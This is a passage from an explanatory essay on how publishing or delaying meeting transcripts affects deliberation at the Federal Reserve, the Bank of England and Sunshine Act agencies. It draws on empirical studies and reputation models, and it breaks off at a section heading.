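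The long series shows how much difference Greenspan's arrival made, which Hansen and colleagues could not have seen because they looked at only eight years, all under him. The dictionary is a weakness because a member who reads out a carefully prepared argument will use plenty of reasoning words, as will one who is changing a colleague's mind. The result is therefore good evidence that members kept giving reasons after 1993, but much weaker evidence that they kept listening to each other's reasons.

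Michael Egesdal, Michael Gill and Martin Rotemberg took a different approach, described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Information Should Central Banks Share?*. The Fed had always published a summary soon after each meeting, which staff wrote with the public in mind. The researchers used the language of these summaries as a sample of how the Fed talks when it expects an audience. If members had also begun to speak for an audience, the transcripts should have become more like the summaries.

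After 1993, the discussions in Federal Reserve meetings and the summaries of them became much more alike. The researchers concluded that most of this change came from the meetings, although the summaries could have moved towards the discussions instead, because readers would eventually be able to compare the two. A handful of words accounted for nearly all of the change. Members said "growth", "market" and "inflation" more often and "think" much less.

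The decline of "think" is the most interesting detail, because people say "I think" when they are trying out an idea or leaving room for doubt. It fits Greenspan's warning about half-formed notions, but the phrase also tends to disappear when someone reads from a script or an editor tidies a transcript. Egesdal and his colleagues rejected changes in transcription as an explanation, citing the history of how staff made the transcripts. Yet the Fed did adopt light editing after 1993, which could account for some of the missing words. The topic model used by Hansen and colleagues can't test this, because they removed "think" from their vocabulary as too common to be informative.

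### Less dissent and better advice

These studies all measure how members talked. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether members gave better advice, which requires a theory of what good advice would have been. They concluded that members disagreed less after the change and were right more often.

In their model, the economy is always either in a boom, when the right policy is to tighten, or in a recession, when the right policy is to loosen. Each member gets a private, imperfect reading of the economy's state and recommends tightening or loosening. Members differ in how accurate their readings are and in which mistake they would rather avoid. A "hawk" mainly fears leaving rates too low in a boom, while a "dove" mainly fears raising them in a recession.

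Each member also has some chance of being an expert, who always knows the true state and recommends accordingly. The others want outsiders to think they are experts. When the discussion is secret, outsiders see only the committee's decision, so one member's recommendation has little effect on his or her reputation. When it is public, they see every recommendation and judge each member by it.

A member who is not an expert recommends tightening if

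Pr(boom | reading) ≥ *π* + *Δ* × *G*

where *π* is the member's bias, *Δ* is how much he or she cares about reputation, and *G* is the expected gain in reputation from recommending looser policy instead. Take an invented hawk with a *π* of 0.3. With no concern for reputation, she recommends tightening whenever she thinks a boom is at least 30 percent likely. An unbiased member would wait for 50 percent. Outsiders know that she is a hawk, so when she calls for tighter policy they learn little about her judgment. When she calls for looser policy, they suspect that she really knows something. If that makes *Δ* × *G* equal to 0.1, her threshold rises to 40 percent, closer to that of an unbiased member. The same pressure lowers a dove's threshold.

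Iaryczower and colleagues call this mimicking, because biased members suppress their leanings to look like experts. It explains how dissent can fall while advice improves. If hawks and doves both move towards the middle, they disagree less and each makes fewer mistakes caused by bias. In the other studies a fall in dissent looks like lost information, but here some of the fall comes from members acting less on their biases.

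The raw recommendations give some support for this. Regional presidents usually favoured higher rates than governors, and the gap narrowed by about 0.07 percentage points after 1993. To separate bias from concern for reputation, the researchers assumed that the change of regime altered the reward for looking clever but not a member's bias. They then calculated how often members would have been right if deliberations had been secret for the whole period from 1970 to 2008, or public for all of it.

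Secrecy did better in booms and publicity did better in recessions, but when the two are weighted by how likely each state was at the time, publicity did better on average throughout the period. This average treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Someone who worries much more about inflation than about unemployment could reasonably prefer secrecy on the same evidence.

The harm from publicity was clearest among the regional presidents. Once they expected publication, their recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own districts, a pattern that was absent before 1993. The estimated chance that a typical president disagreed with the chairman fell from 29 percent to zero as local unemployment went from three points below the national rate to just over three points above it. The presidents may have had their own banks' directors and local businesses in mind, and in the model their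 attention to local conditions made their advice on national policy worse.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Nobody observed whether a recommendation was correct, so the model counts one as "correct" if it matches the state of the economy that the model infers from staff forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. The model predicts about 70 percent of individual recommendations. Real policy choices also involve more than two options, and a sensible recommendation can turn out badly.

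The model also leaves out conversation. Each member forms a view from private information and states it, and nobody learns from what a colleague says. Greenspan feared that members would stop offering unfinished ideas that might help someone else think. That harm can't appear in the model, because one member's idea can't improve another's advice there. The model leaves out the discipline effect too, since a member's accuracy does not depend on whether the discussion is public. The estimated benefit of publicity comes entirely from how members report what they already know.

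The 2026 model leaves out preparation. The researchers argue that because members have large and capable staffs, the temptation to shade one's opinion matters more than the temptation to be lazy. Hansen and colleagues still found signs of extra preparation. The two studies also differ on who cared most about reputation. In the 2026 model, the typical governor cared most, but Hansen and colleagues' results grew stronger when governors were left out. In both studies, newcomers cared more than veterans.

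Until May 1976, the committee kept a Memorandum of Discussion, which it released after about five years. Members who spoke in the early 1970s could therefore expect a version of their arguments to become public on almost the same schedule as members who spoke in 1995. Iaryczower and colleagues treat all meetings before November 1993 as secret, so for roughly a quarter of that period their model overstates the difference between the two regimes.

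### What the delay contributed

Every study of the 1993 change compares a five-year lag with expected secrecy, so none can divide the effect between publication and delay.

The transcripts cannot show how much the five-year delay protected discussion. Members asked 29 percent fewer questions in the policy discussion when they expected release after five years. If, for example, they would have asked 60 percent fewer with next-day release, the delay prevented about half of the decline. If they would have asked 29 percent fewer in either case, the public waited five years for no benefit to the discussion.

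Gardner and Woolley found no lasting harm to reasoning with a five-year lag. But they go beyond their evidence when they say that five years seems sufficient to protect the Fed's independence and that the Bank of England's eight years is more than enough. To show that the lag prevented harm, they would also need evidence that a shorter lag causes it.

The newcomers' use of numbers suggests that some incentive to prepare survived the long delay before release, though such a delay could in theory remove it. How much stronger the incentive would have been with a one-year delay is unknown.

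To measure the effect of delay itself, researchers would need a committee that changed how long it waited to publish its transcripts but kept publishing the same kind. Comparing the Fed with a central bank that waits ten years would not be enough, because the banks also differ in their members, their chairmen and how they run meetings. Researchers can't make the comparison using the Fed's transcripts alone, because the Fed has kept the delay at about five years since it adopted the rule.

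## How debate moves to meetings that are not recorded

A transcript covers only what people say while the recorder is running. FOMC members asked fewer questions in the policy discussion after 1993, but they may have asked the others in somebody's office a day earlier. Greenspan had predicted something like this when he told Congress that the openness it wanted would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions", and that the formal meeting would then merely announce what members had already agreed.

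Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, worked out when a committee would have reason to move its debate to unrecorded meetings, then looked for signs of this at the Fed.

### A committee that wants to look unanimous

In their model, three members decide whether to change an interest rate. They initially lean against the change because its expected payoff is negative. The state of the economy adds a shock to that payoff, and the shock is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member privately gets a favourable or unfavourable signal about the shock. A smart member's signal is always right, and any other member's is right half the time. Each member is smart with probability *π*, and nobody knows who is smart, including the members themselves.

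Members want the decision to turn out well, and they also want outsiders to think they are smart. The weight *λ* measures how much they care about looking smart. Since smart members always get the same signal, a disagreement proves that at least one member is not smart. Outsiders therefore read agreement as a sign of competence.

The paper uses algebra, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose *π* is 0.5, the prior payoff is −0.6 and the shock is plus or minus 1. A signal is then right three times out of four. After three favourable signals, the change has an expected payoff of about +0.33. After two favourable signals and one unfavourable one, the chance of a good shock is 75 percent, so the expected shock is +0.5 and the expected payoff is −0.1. The committee should therefore make the change only if all three signals are favourable.

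Suppose first that the meeting is closed and outsiders see only the decision. If they trust the committee to follow that rule, a change tells them that all three members agreed. Their belief that any one member is smart becomes

*π*(1 + 2*π* + *π*²) / (1 + 3*π*²) = 0.643

If the committee leaves the rate alone, the members may have agreed that the change was a bad idea, or they may have been split. The belief falls to

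*π*(7 − 2*π* − *π*²) / (7 − 3*π*²) = 0.46

Making the change therefore raises each member's reputation by 0.183. When only two signals are favourable, members weigh *λ* times that gain against an expected loss of 0.1. If *λ* is above about 0.55 (0.1 divided by 0.183), they are tempted to make a bad change because it makes them look unanimous.

Members with a high *λ* make the bad change only some of the time. If they made it every time, outsiders would learn that a change often follows a split, and making a change would no longer improve anyone's reputation. With *λ* at 1, they make it about 32 percent of the time when two signals are favourable. The direction of the error depends on which option needs unanimity. A committee that would leave rates alone only if all three members opposed a change would be tempted to do nothing too often.

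### What a transcript changes

If outsiders can read what each member said, they don't have to guess from the decision whether members agreed. The table gives the outsiders' beliefs in each case, using the same inputs.

| What outsiders see | Belief that a given member is smart |
|---|---|
| Closed meeting, change made | 0.643 |
| Closed meeting, no change | 0.46 |
| Transcript, all three agree | 0.643 |
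| Transcript, this member and one other agree | 0.5 |
| Transcript, this member is alone | 0.167 |

In the model, a fully open meeting produces the right decision, and the public learns more about each member. Once the members have spoken, their reputations are fixed, so a bad change can't improve them. Members also do best by reporting their signals honestly, since each colleague is more likely than not to have received the same one.

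But any member might end up alone. Suppose two of them talk beforehand and discover that they disagree. If they say so in the meeting, the third member is equally likely to side with either of them, so each can expect a reputation of 0.333, the average of 0.5 for being in the majority and 0.167 for being alone. If they agree to say the same thing, the third member will either join them or be left alone, and each of the two can expect a reputation of 0.571. These figures assume that outsiders take the transcript at face value. Since a pre-meeting carries no penalty in the model, the two members benefit from holding one.

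If all three attend the pre-meeting, the transcript will show them supporting whatever they settled there. Outsiders are then in the same position as with a closed meeting, and the temptation to make a bad change returns.

Releasing transcripts after a lag may not stop members from all stating the same opinion in public, even though readers of an old transcript know how the economy turned out. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007), a shorter version of the argument, considers outsiders with that knowledge. Each member then wants to appear to have been right. After exchanging views in private, members can see which opinion is most likely to be correct, and all of them adopt it in public.

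### Leaving someone out

At the Fed, the governors work together in Washington, while the regional bank presidents are spread across the country. The 2006 paper therefore also considers a pre-meeting that two governors hold without a bank president.

The harm is easiest to see when two favourable signals justify a change. This is the case if the prior payoff rises from −0.6 to −0.4, which makes a change on two favourable signals worth +0.1. In a closed meeting, the committee then gets every decision right, because when it is split it can decide either way without one decision looking more unanimous than the other.

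If the governors meet first and find that they disagree, they decide to oppose the change, since wrongly making it would bring a loss of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for wrongly rejecting it. The president's signal should have settled the matter, but the governors have made up their minds before the president speaks. If that signal is favourable, the committee misses a worthwhile change, which happens in nearly one meeting in five. The governors still find meeting first worthwhile if *λ* is above 0.21.

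The comparison is less one-sided when a change needs three favourable signals. With the original prior payoff of −0.6, governors who disagree are tempted to feign support for the change once *λ* passes about 0.39, compared with 0.55 in a closed meeting. If they oppose the change and the president then supports it, outsiders' belief in each governor falls to 0.389. If they support it along with the president, the belief is 0.643. (One of the paper's printed formulas for these beliefs appears to contain an error, so the figures here come directly from the rules of probability.)

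But a president who opposes the change can now stop it, which prevents some of the bad changes that a closed committee would make. With these inputs, the pre-meeting produces more bad changes than a closed meeting when *λ* is between about 0.4 and 0.7, and fewer when *λ* is higher. The transcript also shows outsiders when the president disagreed with the governors, which a closed meeting would not.

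### Greenspan's visits

Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described the Fed's pre-meetings in his memoir. When Meyer joined the Fed, Greenspan visited each governor by appointment during the week before an FOMC meeting and explained how he saw the economy and which way he was leaning. Meyer thought the purpose was to make sure of the votes.

Greenspan later gave up these visits and instead used the governors' own Monday meeting, which took place the day before the FOMC met and did not include the regional presidents. Meyer called it "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's session, where people delivered prepared remarks. He had also heard that FOMC presentations were more spontaneous until the committee decided to release its transcripts. Members wanted to sound coherent to someone reading their words five years later, so most of them, and soon Meyer too, wrote out their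 remarks and read them aloud.

Meyer's account is good evidence that the pre-meetings took place and that the real discussion sometimes happened there, but weaker evidence that the transcripts caused them. He arrived in 1996, so he never saw how Greenspan prepared for meetings before 1993. A chairman who wants votes also has reason to visit his colleagues even if no transcript will be published.

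Swank and colleagues looked for further evidence in Ellen Meade's readings of the transcripts, comparing 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with 32 from 1994 to 1997. Among voting members, the number of dissents that governors voiced fell 71 percent, from 17 to 5, while the number from regional presidents fell 29 percent, from 31 to 22. One would expect this pattern if the governors were settling their differences before meetings and the presidents were not. The researchers did not think the decline came from the committee having easier decisions after 1993, since it departed from the leaning it had adopted at the previous meeting eight times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

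Their other evidence is less convincing. They argue that members' speech and votes converged, because the number of members who voiced dissent and then voted with Greenspan fell from 27 to 16. But fewer members were voicing dissent at all. Of those who did, 56 percent voted with Greenspan before the change and 59 percent after it, so dissenters were about as likely to give way as before.

Dissenting votes fell even faster than voiced dissents, from 35 to 13. The committee had published its votes all along, so the release of transcripts did not make dissenting votes more visible. Pre-meetings could still explain the fall if they settled disputes before anyone voted. The arrival of more moderate members or greater pressure from Greenspan for agreement could also explain it.

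### The evidence from the presidents

Newcomers' withdrawal from the policy discussion looked greater when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan. Newcomers' statements fell by 60 percent relative to veterans', compared with 34 percent before the exclusion, and their questions fell by 81 percent, compared with 52 percent. This counts against the explanation that new members might have spoken less in the formal meeting because they had already had their say in private. Some results for the economic discussion weakened, however. Among presidents alone, there was no longer significant evidence that newcomers' topics had moved away from the committee's average.

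So Greenspan's talks with governors can't be the direct reason new presidents went quiet, but they could be an indirect one. In the pre-meeting model, the president speaks honestly, but the governors have already made up their minds. A new president who suspects this has little reason to ask questions, while a veteran may be more willing to ask them anyway. Hansen and colleagues suggest instead that presidents worry more about their reputations because they answer to the boards of their own banks as well as to Congress and the public. The transcripts aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because they include neither the governors' private talks nor the presidents' reasons for keeping quiet.

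Hansen and colleagues also doubt that the FOMC could have moved its real decisions elsewhere. Although its meetings are closed to the public, the committee stays close to the rules of the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which would prohibit a pre-meeting of the whole committee. But the Act does not prevent a chairman from talking to one colleague at a time. Because it also applies to the Fed's Board of Governors, Greenspan had a reason to see governors separately long before anyone planned to release transcripts.

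### Meetings that opened at once

The Sunshine Act covers about seventy federal agencies, each run by a board or commission. When enough members to take official action deliberate together, the agency must usually give a week's notice and let the public watch. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal memos to protect their deliberations. *Government in the Sunshine Act*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, explains that the Sunshine Act has no such exemption because Congress wanted as much of the process as possible to be visible. The public therefore hears any bad idea a member tries out at an open meeting immediately, rather than after a delay.

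The Act lets members avoid open meetings in several ways. They can talk in groups too small to take official action, or vote by passing documents around, a procedure called notational voting. The Supreme Court added another way in 1984 when it ruled that an informal background discussion is not a meeting if members only clarify issues or air their differences, according to the encyclopedia entry *Government in the Sunshine Act (1976)*.

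*Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1984) found that agency members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters in open meetings. Congress had expected this reluctance to pass after a period of adjustment, but it had not. In some agencies, members had turned instead to one-to-one talks, messages carried by staff, memos and written votes. These changes tended to strengthen the staff and the chairman at the expense of the members as a group. One-to-one talks could plausibly have this effect, since someone who speaks to every member separately knows more than any of them about what the others think.

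ACUS acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure the quality of agencies' decisions under the Act. Its findings are good evidence that members changed how they talked to each other, but cannot show whether the decisions got worse.

The Sunshine Act restricts the smallest agencies most. On a commission with three members, two are enough to take official action, so any substantive conversation between two of them can count as a meeting. Sapper, in *How A Badly Drafted Sunshine Act Hobbles a Federal Agency*, argues that this has hobbled the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes over workplace safety citations. It has three members, like the committee in the pre-meeting model, but two of them can't lawfully hold a pre-meeting as the two governors do. The Federal Communications Commission has five seats, so two commissioners can talk privately, but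 adding a third makes the conversation a meeting. Critics there blamed both the Act and the commission's recent leaders for what Corbin (2009), in *The toxic effect of the Sunshine Act*, described as a toxic culture.

Others blame the officials. Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* reports the view that members are public servants and should have to deliberate in public, even if they find it awkward. That might work for a city council whose members are used to arguing in front of voters, but it would be hard to enforce, because a law that requires open meetings can't make members say anything useful in them.

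Written voting has become routine at many agencies. In a survey of 32 agencies for a 2014 study, 14 reported settling more than three-quarters of their business this way, according to ACUS. Transparency advocates complained that this undermined the spirit of the Act. The agencies replied that they could not operate efficiently if they had to make every substantive decision in a full meeting. Both could be right, because the survey did not measure how many of the matters decided in writing deserved a debate.

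### What a lag would prevent

None of this research compares an agency that opens its discussions immediately with a similar agency that opens them after a delay. We therefore have to infer whether a delay would help from people's reasons for avoiding open meetings.

Using staff as go-betweens is the practice that delayed release seems most likely to prevent. Commissioners sent messages through their staff largely because they could not talk as a group in private. If the record stayed closed for several years, they could meet and argue directly. The FOMC still holds full discussions under its five-year rule, even if members now read more of their remarks from a script.

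One-to-one talks are harder to prevent. A lag removes one reason for them, the fear of appearing in the next day's newspaper. But Greenspan visited governors to secure votes even when the lag was five years, and that motive had little to do with publicity. Many people would also choose private conversations simply because they are easier and more pleasant than formal ones.

The result is similar in the model. Where a pre-meeting has no downside for the governors, even a slight concern for reputation leads them to hold one, so a lag does not stop them. A lag can make a difference where the pre-meeting leads to worse decisions, as when the governors ignore a president whose signal should have been decisive. In that example, they met beforehand if *λ* was above 0.21. If each year of delay makes a reputation worth a tenth less to them, a five-year lag raises that threshold to about 0.36, and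 some governors who would have held a pre-meeting no longer do. But outsiders can judge only by the decision until the transcript comes out, which brings back part of the closed committee's temptation to make a bad change.

Delaying the release of records could reduce written voting where members use it to avoid an audience, but it would do little where agencies use it to save time. Unlike unrecorded conversations, written votes also leave documents that a delayed-release rule can require an agency to keep and publish. A ballot may record only yes or no, but the memos that members exchange beforehand often contain their arguments.

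In 1995, a special committee of ACUS proposed a trial of a very short release lag. For five to seven years, members of participating agencies could have met in private if they published a detailed summary within five days, listing who attended, what they discussed and the nature of the discussion. In return, they would have decided important matters in open meetings instead of by written vote. ACUS temporarily closed soon afterwards, and its full membership never considered the plan, though ACUS said in 2014 that it was still interested. The trial would have shown whether members abandon their workarounds when they can lawfully meet in private, but a summary released within five days is very different from a transcript released after five years.

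In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States settled for recommending better disclosure. In an early draft, *Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century* (2014), it proposed that agencies describe all the substantive business they conducted outside open meetings, including through a series of one-to-one talks. In the final recommendation, it asked agencies only to summarize what they decided in closed meetings and by written vote, not to report one-to-one talks or what individual members said in private.

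## The Bank of England's split between private discussion and recorded decision

The Bank of England has made unrecorded discussion an official part of setting interest rates. Its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) first debates the economy without being recorded. At later meetings, members explain which interest rate they want and vote, and the Bank publishes transcripts of those meetings after eight years. Five of the committee's nine members are Bank officials, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank.

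### The erased tapes

Until 2014 the Bank taped MPC meetings only so staff could check the minutes, and erased the tapes once the minutes came out two weeks later. This had been public knowledge since at least 2012, though few people seemed to understand it, according to City A.M.'s *Why you'll never see the Bank of England's meeting transcripts*.

Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked about the tapes of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee meetings at a hearing on 11 March 2014. Martens (2014), a financial blogger hostile to central banks, published the exchange. Paul Fisher, the Bank's executive director for markets, said that the Bank kept no version of the minutes other than the published one. He said staff had tried to transcribe the Monetary Policy Committee's early meetings, but the talk was too free-flowing to turn into a text that made sense. Tyrie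 asked whether members had been shouting and throwing things, and said that even the House of Commons managed a transcript on a good day. HuffPost UK reports that one MP muttered "shades of Nixon" when Fisher also argued that members might not speak frankly if the Bank kept the recordings.

The worry about frankness justifies delaying publication as much as destroying the tapes, and Tyrie had already mentioned the Fed's five-year lag. Fisher's preference for a single version is harder to defend, because MPC members approved the minutes line by line, and without the tapes nobody could compare what they had said with what they had agreed to publish. Conway noted in *The Bank of England needs to conquer its addiction to secrecy* that the same hearing revealed wide differences between the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, and his colleagues, although the minutes had suggested little disagreement.

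On 30 April the Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who is now the Fed's chairman, to review its practice of destroying tapes of Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) meetings. Euro2day's *Bank of England reviews practice of destroying MPC meeting tapes* called this a significant U-turn.

### What Warsh heard

Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, drew on recordings of several meetings and on interviews with everyone who had served on the MPC since 2007. At the time, the committee met on a Wednesday afternoon and again the next morning. He found that the two days differed so much that they needed different rules.

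On Wednesday about fifteen people sat in a small room. A member introduced each topic, such as financial markets or wages and prices, and the others tested explanations for puzzling data. They interrupted each other, played devil's advocate and dropped ideas that didn't hold up. On Thursday each member spoke for five to ten minutes about the right interest rate and then voted. The deputy governor for monetary policy always went first and the governor last. Most members had brought written statements.

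Warsh described the contrast using terms from the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto. In inquiry, people share raw information, question their own assumptions and keep several options open, whereas in advocacy they have already chosen a position and select evidence to support it. Garvin and Roberto associate inquiry with better decisions, and Warsh thought Wednesday's discussion was a fine example of inquiry.

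He advised the Bank to stop recording the Wednesday discussion because the prospect of publication might have a "chilling effect". By Thursday, members had considered the arguments overnight and settled their views, so he thought publication would do much less harm. He recommended publishing transcripts of the Thursday meeting after five to ten years.

Carney reminded the members at the start of those meetings that Warsh would be listening, so they may have been on their best behaviour. The free discussion Warsh admired took place with that knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would have talked as freely for the public, because he was a fellow central banker and was not going to publish their remarks. Current and former members described the same contrast between the two days in interviews, which makes his account more reliable than if it rested on the recordings alone.

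Evidence from the Fed offers some support for where he drew the line between private discussion and recorded decision. Among newcomers to the FOMC, the signs of discipline came from the economic discussion and the signs of conformity from the less scripted policy discussion. Publication seems to have helped when members had prepared remarks and hurt when they had to improvise. The MPC's Wednesday discussion resembled the Fed's economic discussion in subject, which by itself would suggest that the Bank was keeping private the part that publication improves. But in style it was closer to the Fed's policy discussion.

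Warsh's explanation of the Fed's problems gives less support to his advice. He believed that transcripts had made its debates less robust, but he also blamed deference to the chairman. The FOMC's size also hampered debate, with 19 participants and about 60 staff in the room. The MPC was much smaller, and its members had outvoted the governor nine times since 1997. If the Fed's problems came partly from the FOMC's size and deference to the chairman, transcripts might have harmed the MPC's discussion less than he feared.

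Warsh also relied on the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, who had analysed FOMC transcripts and interviewed members. She found that prepared speeches had become more common over time, but that the timing did not readily fit the 1993 decision to publish the transcripts. Warsh disclosed that her husband, Andrew Bailey, was a deputy governor of the Bank at the time. According to the LSE, her university, Warsh used her research as evidence to resist calls for transcribing everything.

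### Why eight years

Legal advice largely determined the Fed's five-year lag. The Bank was freer to choose because freedom of information law does not cover its monetary policy work. Warsh compared several periods to find a suitable lag.

| Period | Length in years |
|---|---|
| Average British business cycle since 1955 | about 6 |
| Average British financial cycle since 1880 | about 13 |
| Average service on the MPC | about 5 |
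| Longest service for an outside member | 6 |
| Governor's single term | 8 |
| Longest service for a deputy governor | 10 |

Warsh gave some weight to the length of the financial cycle, a long swing in credit and asset prices, but thought it unnecessary to wait for one to finish before releasing transcripts. His main concern was that members should feel free to change their minds. If old transcripts came out while the committee was still raising rates, members might cling to what they had said at the start. He also thought outsiders could judge a decision more fairly once the business cycle was over.

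But he wanted the delay to weaken members' career concerns without removing them. After five to ten years, he argued, many members would still have reputations to protect, even if they had left the Bank.

Warsh admitted that there was no precise way to find the best lag and left the Bank to choose one within his range. That range runs from the Fed's five years to the Bank of Japan's ten, so precedent may have influenced him as much as the cycles did.

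The committee chose a delay of eight years. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether the number came from the governor's maximum term. Carney mentioned the term, but also the six-year business cycle and the longer financial one, according to the transcript in the Bank of England's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014). He said the delay was long enough for members to change their views, yet "proximate enough to be relevant". Many people had used the Fed's crisis transcripts to judge how individual governors performed, and he expected them to judge MPC members the same way.

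With an eight-year lag, most members will have left before anyone can read what they said. Even an outside member who serves two full terms leaves at least two years before their first transcript appears, and a governor's single term also ends before publication begins. A deputy governor who stays for ten years could still be in office when transcripts from the first year or so come out. Unless members move to another post at the Bank, Parliament can rarely question them about their old remarks while they still set interest rates. A five-year lag would have let it question more of them, since two-fifths of members up to 2014 had served for at least five years.

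Waiting for the business cycle to end fits Prat's advice that institutions should not reveal a choice before its consequences are known. But none of the periods Warsh compared is a measure of candour. Outsiders may learn who was right once a recession ends, but that doesn't make a member less afraid of having looked foolish. Warsh and Carney gave sensible reasons for an eight-year delay, but no evidence that members would speak more freely than with a five-year delay, or less freely than with a ten-year one.

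### What the Bank publishes

The Bank accepted Warsh's recommendations and went further on the minutes. He had suggested a short statement on the day of each decision. The Bank of England (2014) promised to publish the full minutes that day, starting in August 2015, and rearranged its meetings to make this possible.

Under the new timetable, members deliberate privately on a Thursday, discuss policy the following Monday and vote on Wednesday, and the Bank announces the result the next day. Staff transcribe the Monday and Wednesday meetings. Members now have four days between the private discussion and the recorded one, instead of one night. They can think more carefully about what they heard, but they also have longer to polish a statement or sound out a colleague privately.

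The Centre for Macroeconomics reports that the changes drew criticism, especially from Barry Eichengreen and Petra Geraats. Both had helped develop the index that Warsh used to compare how open central banks were.

The rule on transcripts applied from the March 2015 meeting. In 2014 The Independent expected the first transcript in March 2023, but the Bank of England releases transcripts a calendar year at a time. It published those for March to December 2015 on 11 January 2024, according to its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). That was almost nine years after the earliest meeting and just over eight after the last. The Bank scheduled the 2017 transcripts for 15 January 2026.

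Each release includes the main staff papers behind the decisions. Carney said officials would stamp and archive these papers at the time of each decision. He reasoned that members who expect readers to judge their votes have an incentive to get any document that influenced them into the file. The 2017 release also reprints the statements, minutes and inflation reports from the time, and the Bank describes its redactions as minimal. The Bank promised to keep audio of the transcribed meetings and release it after twenty years, because historians had told Warsh that they wanted to hear how members spoke.

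If the transcripts sound like prepared speeches, publication may not be the cause. Most members were already bringing written statements when Warsh listened to them in 2014, before the Bank had agreed to publish anything. Researchers can't test whether members became more guarded by comparing meetings before and after the change, as the Fed's old transcripts allowed, because the Bank erased the earlier recordings. They also can't check whether the private discussion is still as lively as Warsh found it, because nobody records it.

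### What the transcripts miss

The obvious objection to the split is that the published part begins after members have made up their minds. Suppose a member arrives on Thursday convinced that a rise in inflation will soon pass. A colleague points out that firms are already offering larger pay rises. On Monday the first member argues for a higher interest rate and cites the pay rises. Eight years later, readers of the transcript will see that argument, but not that it came from a colleague or that it changed the member's mind.

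Warsh had several answers to this. He asked for fuller minutes of the private discussion, setting out the competing explanations and how much weight members gave to each. The staff papers would show what information members had started with. The recorded statements also served a purpose, because members who had lost the argument that month were often trying to win over colleagues for the next vote. Some members also preferred to hear the others before voting, so a few may still have been open to persuasion.

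The minutes are a weak substitute for a transcript. They do not name the people who held each view in the private discussion, and members approve the text themselves. Publishing them with the decision leaves only a week to write up the private discussion, down from two. Since investors read the minutes at once, members also have good reason to keep out anything that could move markets by accident. Tyrie had objected to relying on minutes because historians would want more than a summary that the Bank had written for immediate use.

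Warsh concluded that the Bank should not record the private discussion because publishing transcripts of it would be dangerous. He could instead have recommended recording it and keeping it closed for longer than the rest, perhaps for the twenty years that he proposed for the audio. One possible reason he did not is that Parliament could later force the Bank to release a sealed recording. Warsh saw a "striking resemblance" between Tyrie's questions and those that forced the Fed to open its files in 1993. His advice protects members from a broken promise of confidentiality, but it also means that historians will never hear the discussion he most admired.

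MPC members often dissented on the record after the whole committee had talked in private, whereas members in the pre-meeting model present a united front. By 2014, about half of the MPC's meetings had produced at least one dissenting vote. Each member answers individually for his or her vote, a tradition that Warsh thought was the best protection against groupthink. A committee that valued unanimity might use the same private session to agree on what to say on the record.

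### The committees that Warsh left alone

Warsh advised against transcripts for two other bodies at the Bank. The board of the Prudential Regulation Authority supervised about 1,700 financial firms, and publishing its debates could have frightened customers away from a bank the board was trying to repair. The Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, also handled confidential information about individual banks. Both bodies decided by consensus, so he saw less need to hold each member responsible for a separate view.

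He gave another reason not to publish transcripts of the Financial Policy Committee's meetings. The committee concentrates on disasters that are unlikely but would do great damage, so if its members do their job well, most of the fears they discuss will never come true. He doubted that publishing the transcripts would improve accountability, and thought it might confuse financial markets.

This argument can also support keeping a record. When a crisis doesn't happen, outsiders can't tell from the outcome whether the committee prevented it or was lucky, so the members' reasoning is one of the few things left to judge them by. But in Prat's model, publishing opinions encourages conformity most when outsiders can't see who was right. Transcripts of the Financial Policy Committee would therefore be most useful to outsiders when members had the strongest reason to distort what they said.

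Warsh recommended that the Bank look at the question again in three to five years, when the committee would have more experience.

### The Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank

The Bank of Japan releases transcripts after ten years. The European Central Bank releases its minutes after thirty years, but in 2014 it announced that it would also publish prompt accounts of its meetings. These accounts do not name speakers. The table compares these rules with those of the Fed and the Bank of England. The last column again applies an illustrative discount of 10% a year to a member's reputation.

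| Central bank | Record | Lag in years | Present value of a reputation worth 100 on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Transcripts of whole meetings | 5 | 59 |
| Bank of England | Transcripts of the policy discussion and vote | 8 | 43 |
| Bank of Japan | Transcripts | 10 | 35 |
| European Central Bank | Minutes | 30 | 4 |

If members discount the future at close to this rate, the Bank of England's rule gives them about three-quarters as much incentive to prepare as the Fed's rule does. The European rule gives them almost none, so any pressure to prepare must come from their colleagues or from the accounts that are published promptly.

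The European Central Bank's first minutes, from 1998, are due for release in 2028, according to City A.M.'s *Why the Bank of England must stop deleting its historical records*. Thirty years should be long enough for most council members to stop worrying about their next job, but until the minutes are released, outsiders can't use them to check whether members spoke more freely. Even then, outsiders will learn less from minutes than they would from transcripts about who interrupted, who asked questions and who changed their mind.

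## Cabinet papers and agency memos opened after decades

According to Press Gazette's *Paul Dacre*, the public had no right to see British government records until the Public Records Act of 1958 set a fifty-year rule, which was reduced to thirty years in 1967. The wait remained thirty years until 2013. The rule covers the minutes of the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that runs the government, along with drafts, letters and officials' advice. Reviewers in each department select files of lasting historical value and send them to the National Archives.

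When the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act took effect in January 2005, the thirty-year wait became a maximum. Anyone can now ask for a record of any age, and the department must release it unless an exemption applies, as the former civil servant Sir Alex Allan explains in *Records Review*. Many exemptions, including the one for policy advice, expire when the record reaches the limit. A British official writing a memo therefore knows roughly the latest date it will be released but not the earliest, whereas an FOMC member knows both.

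### Fifteen years or twenty

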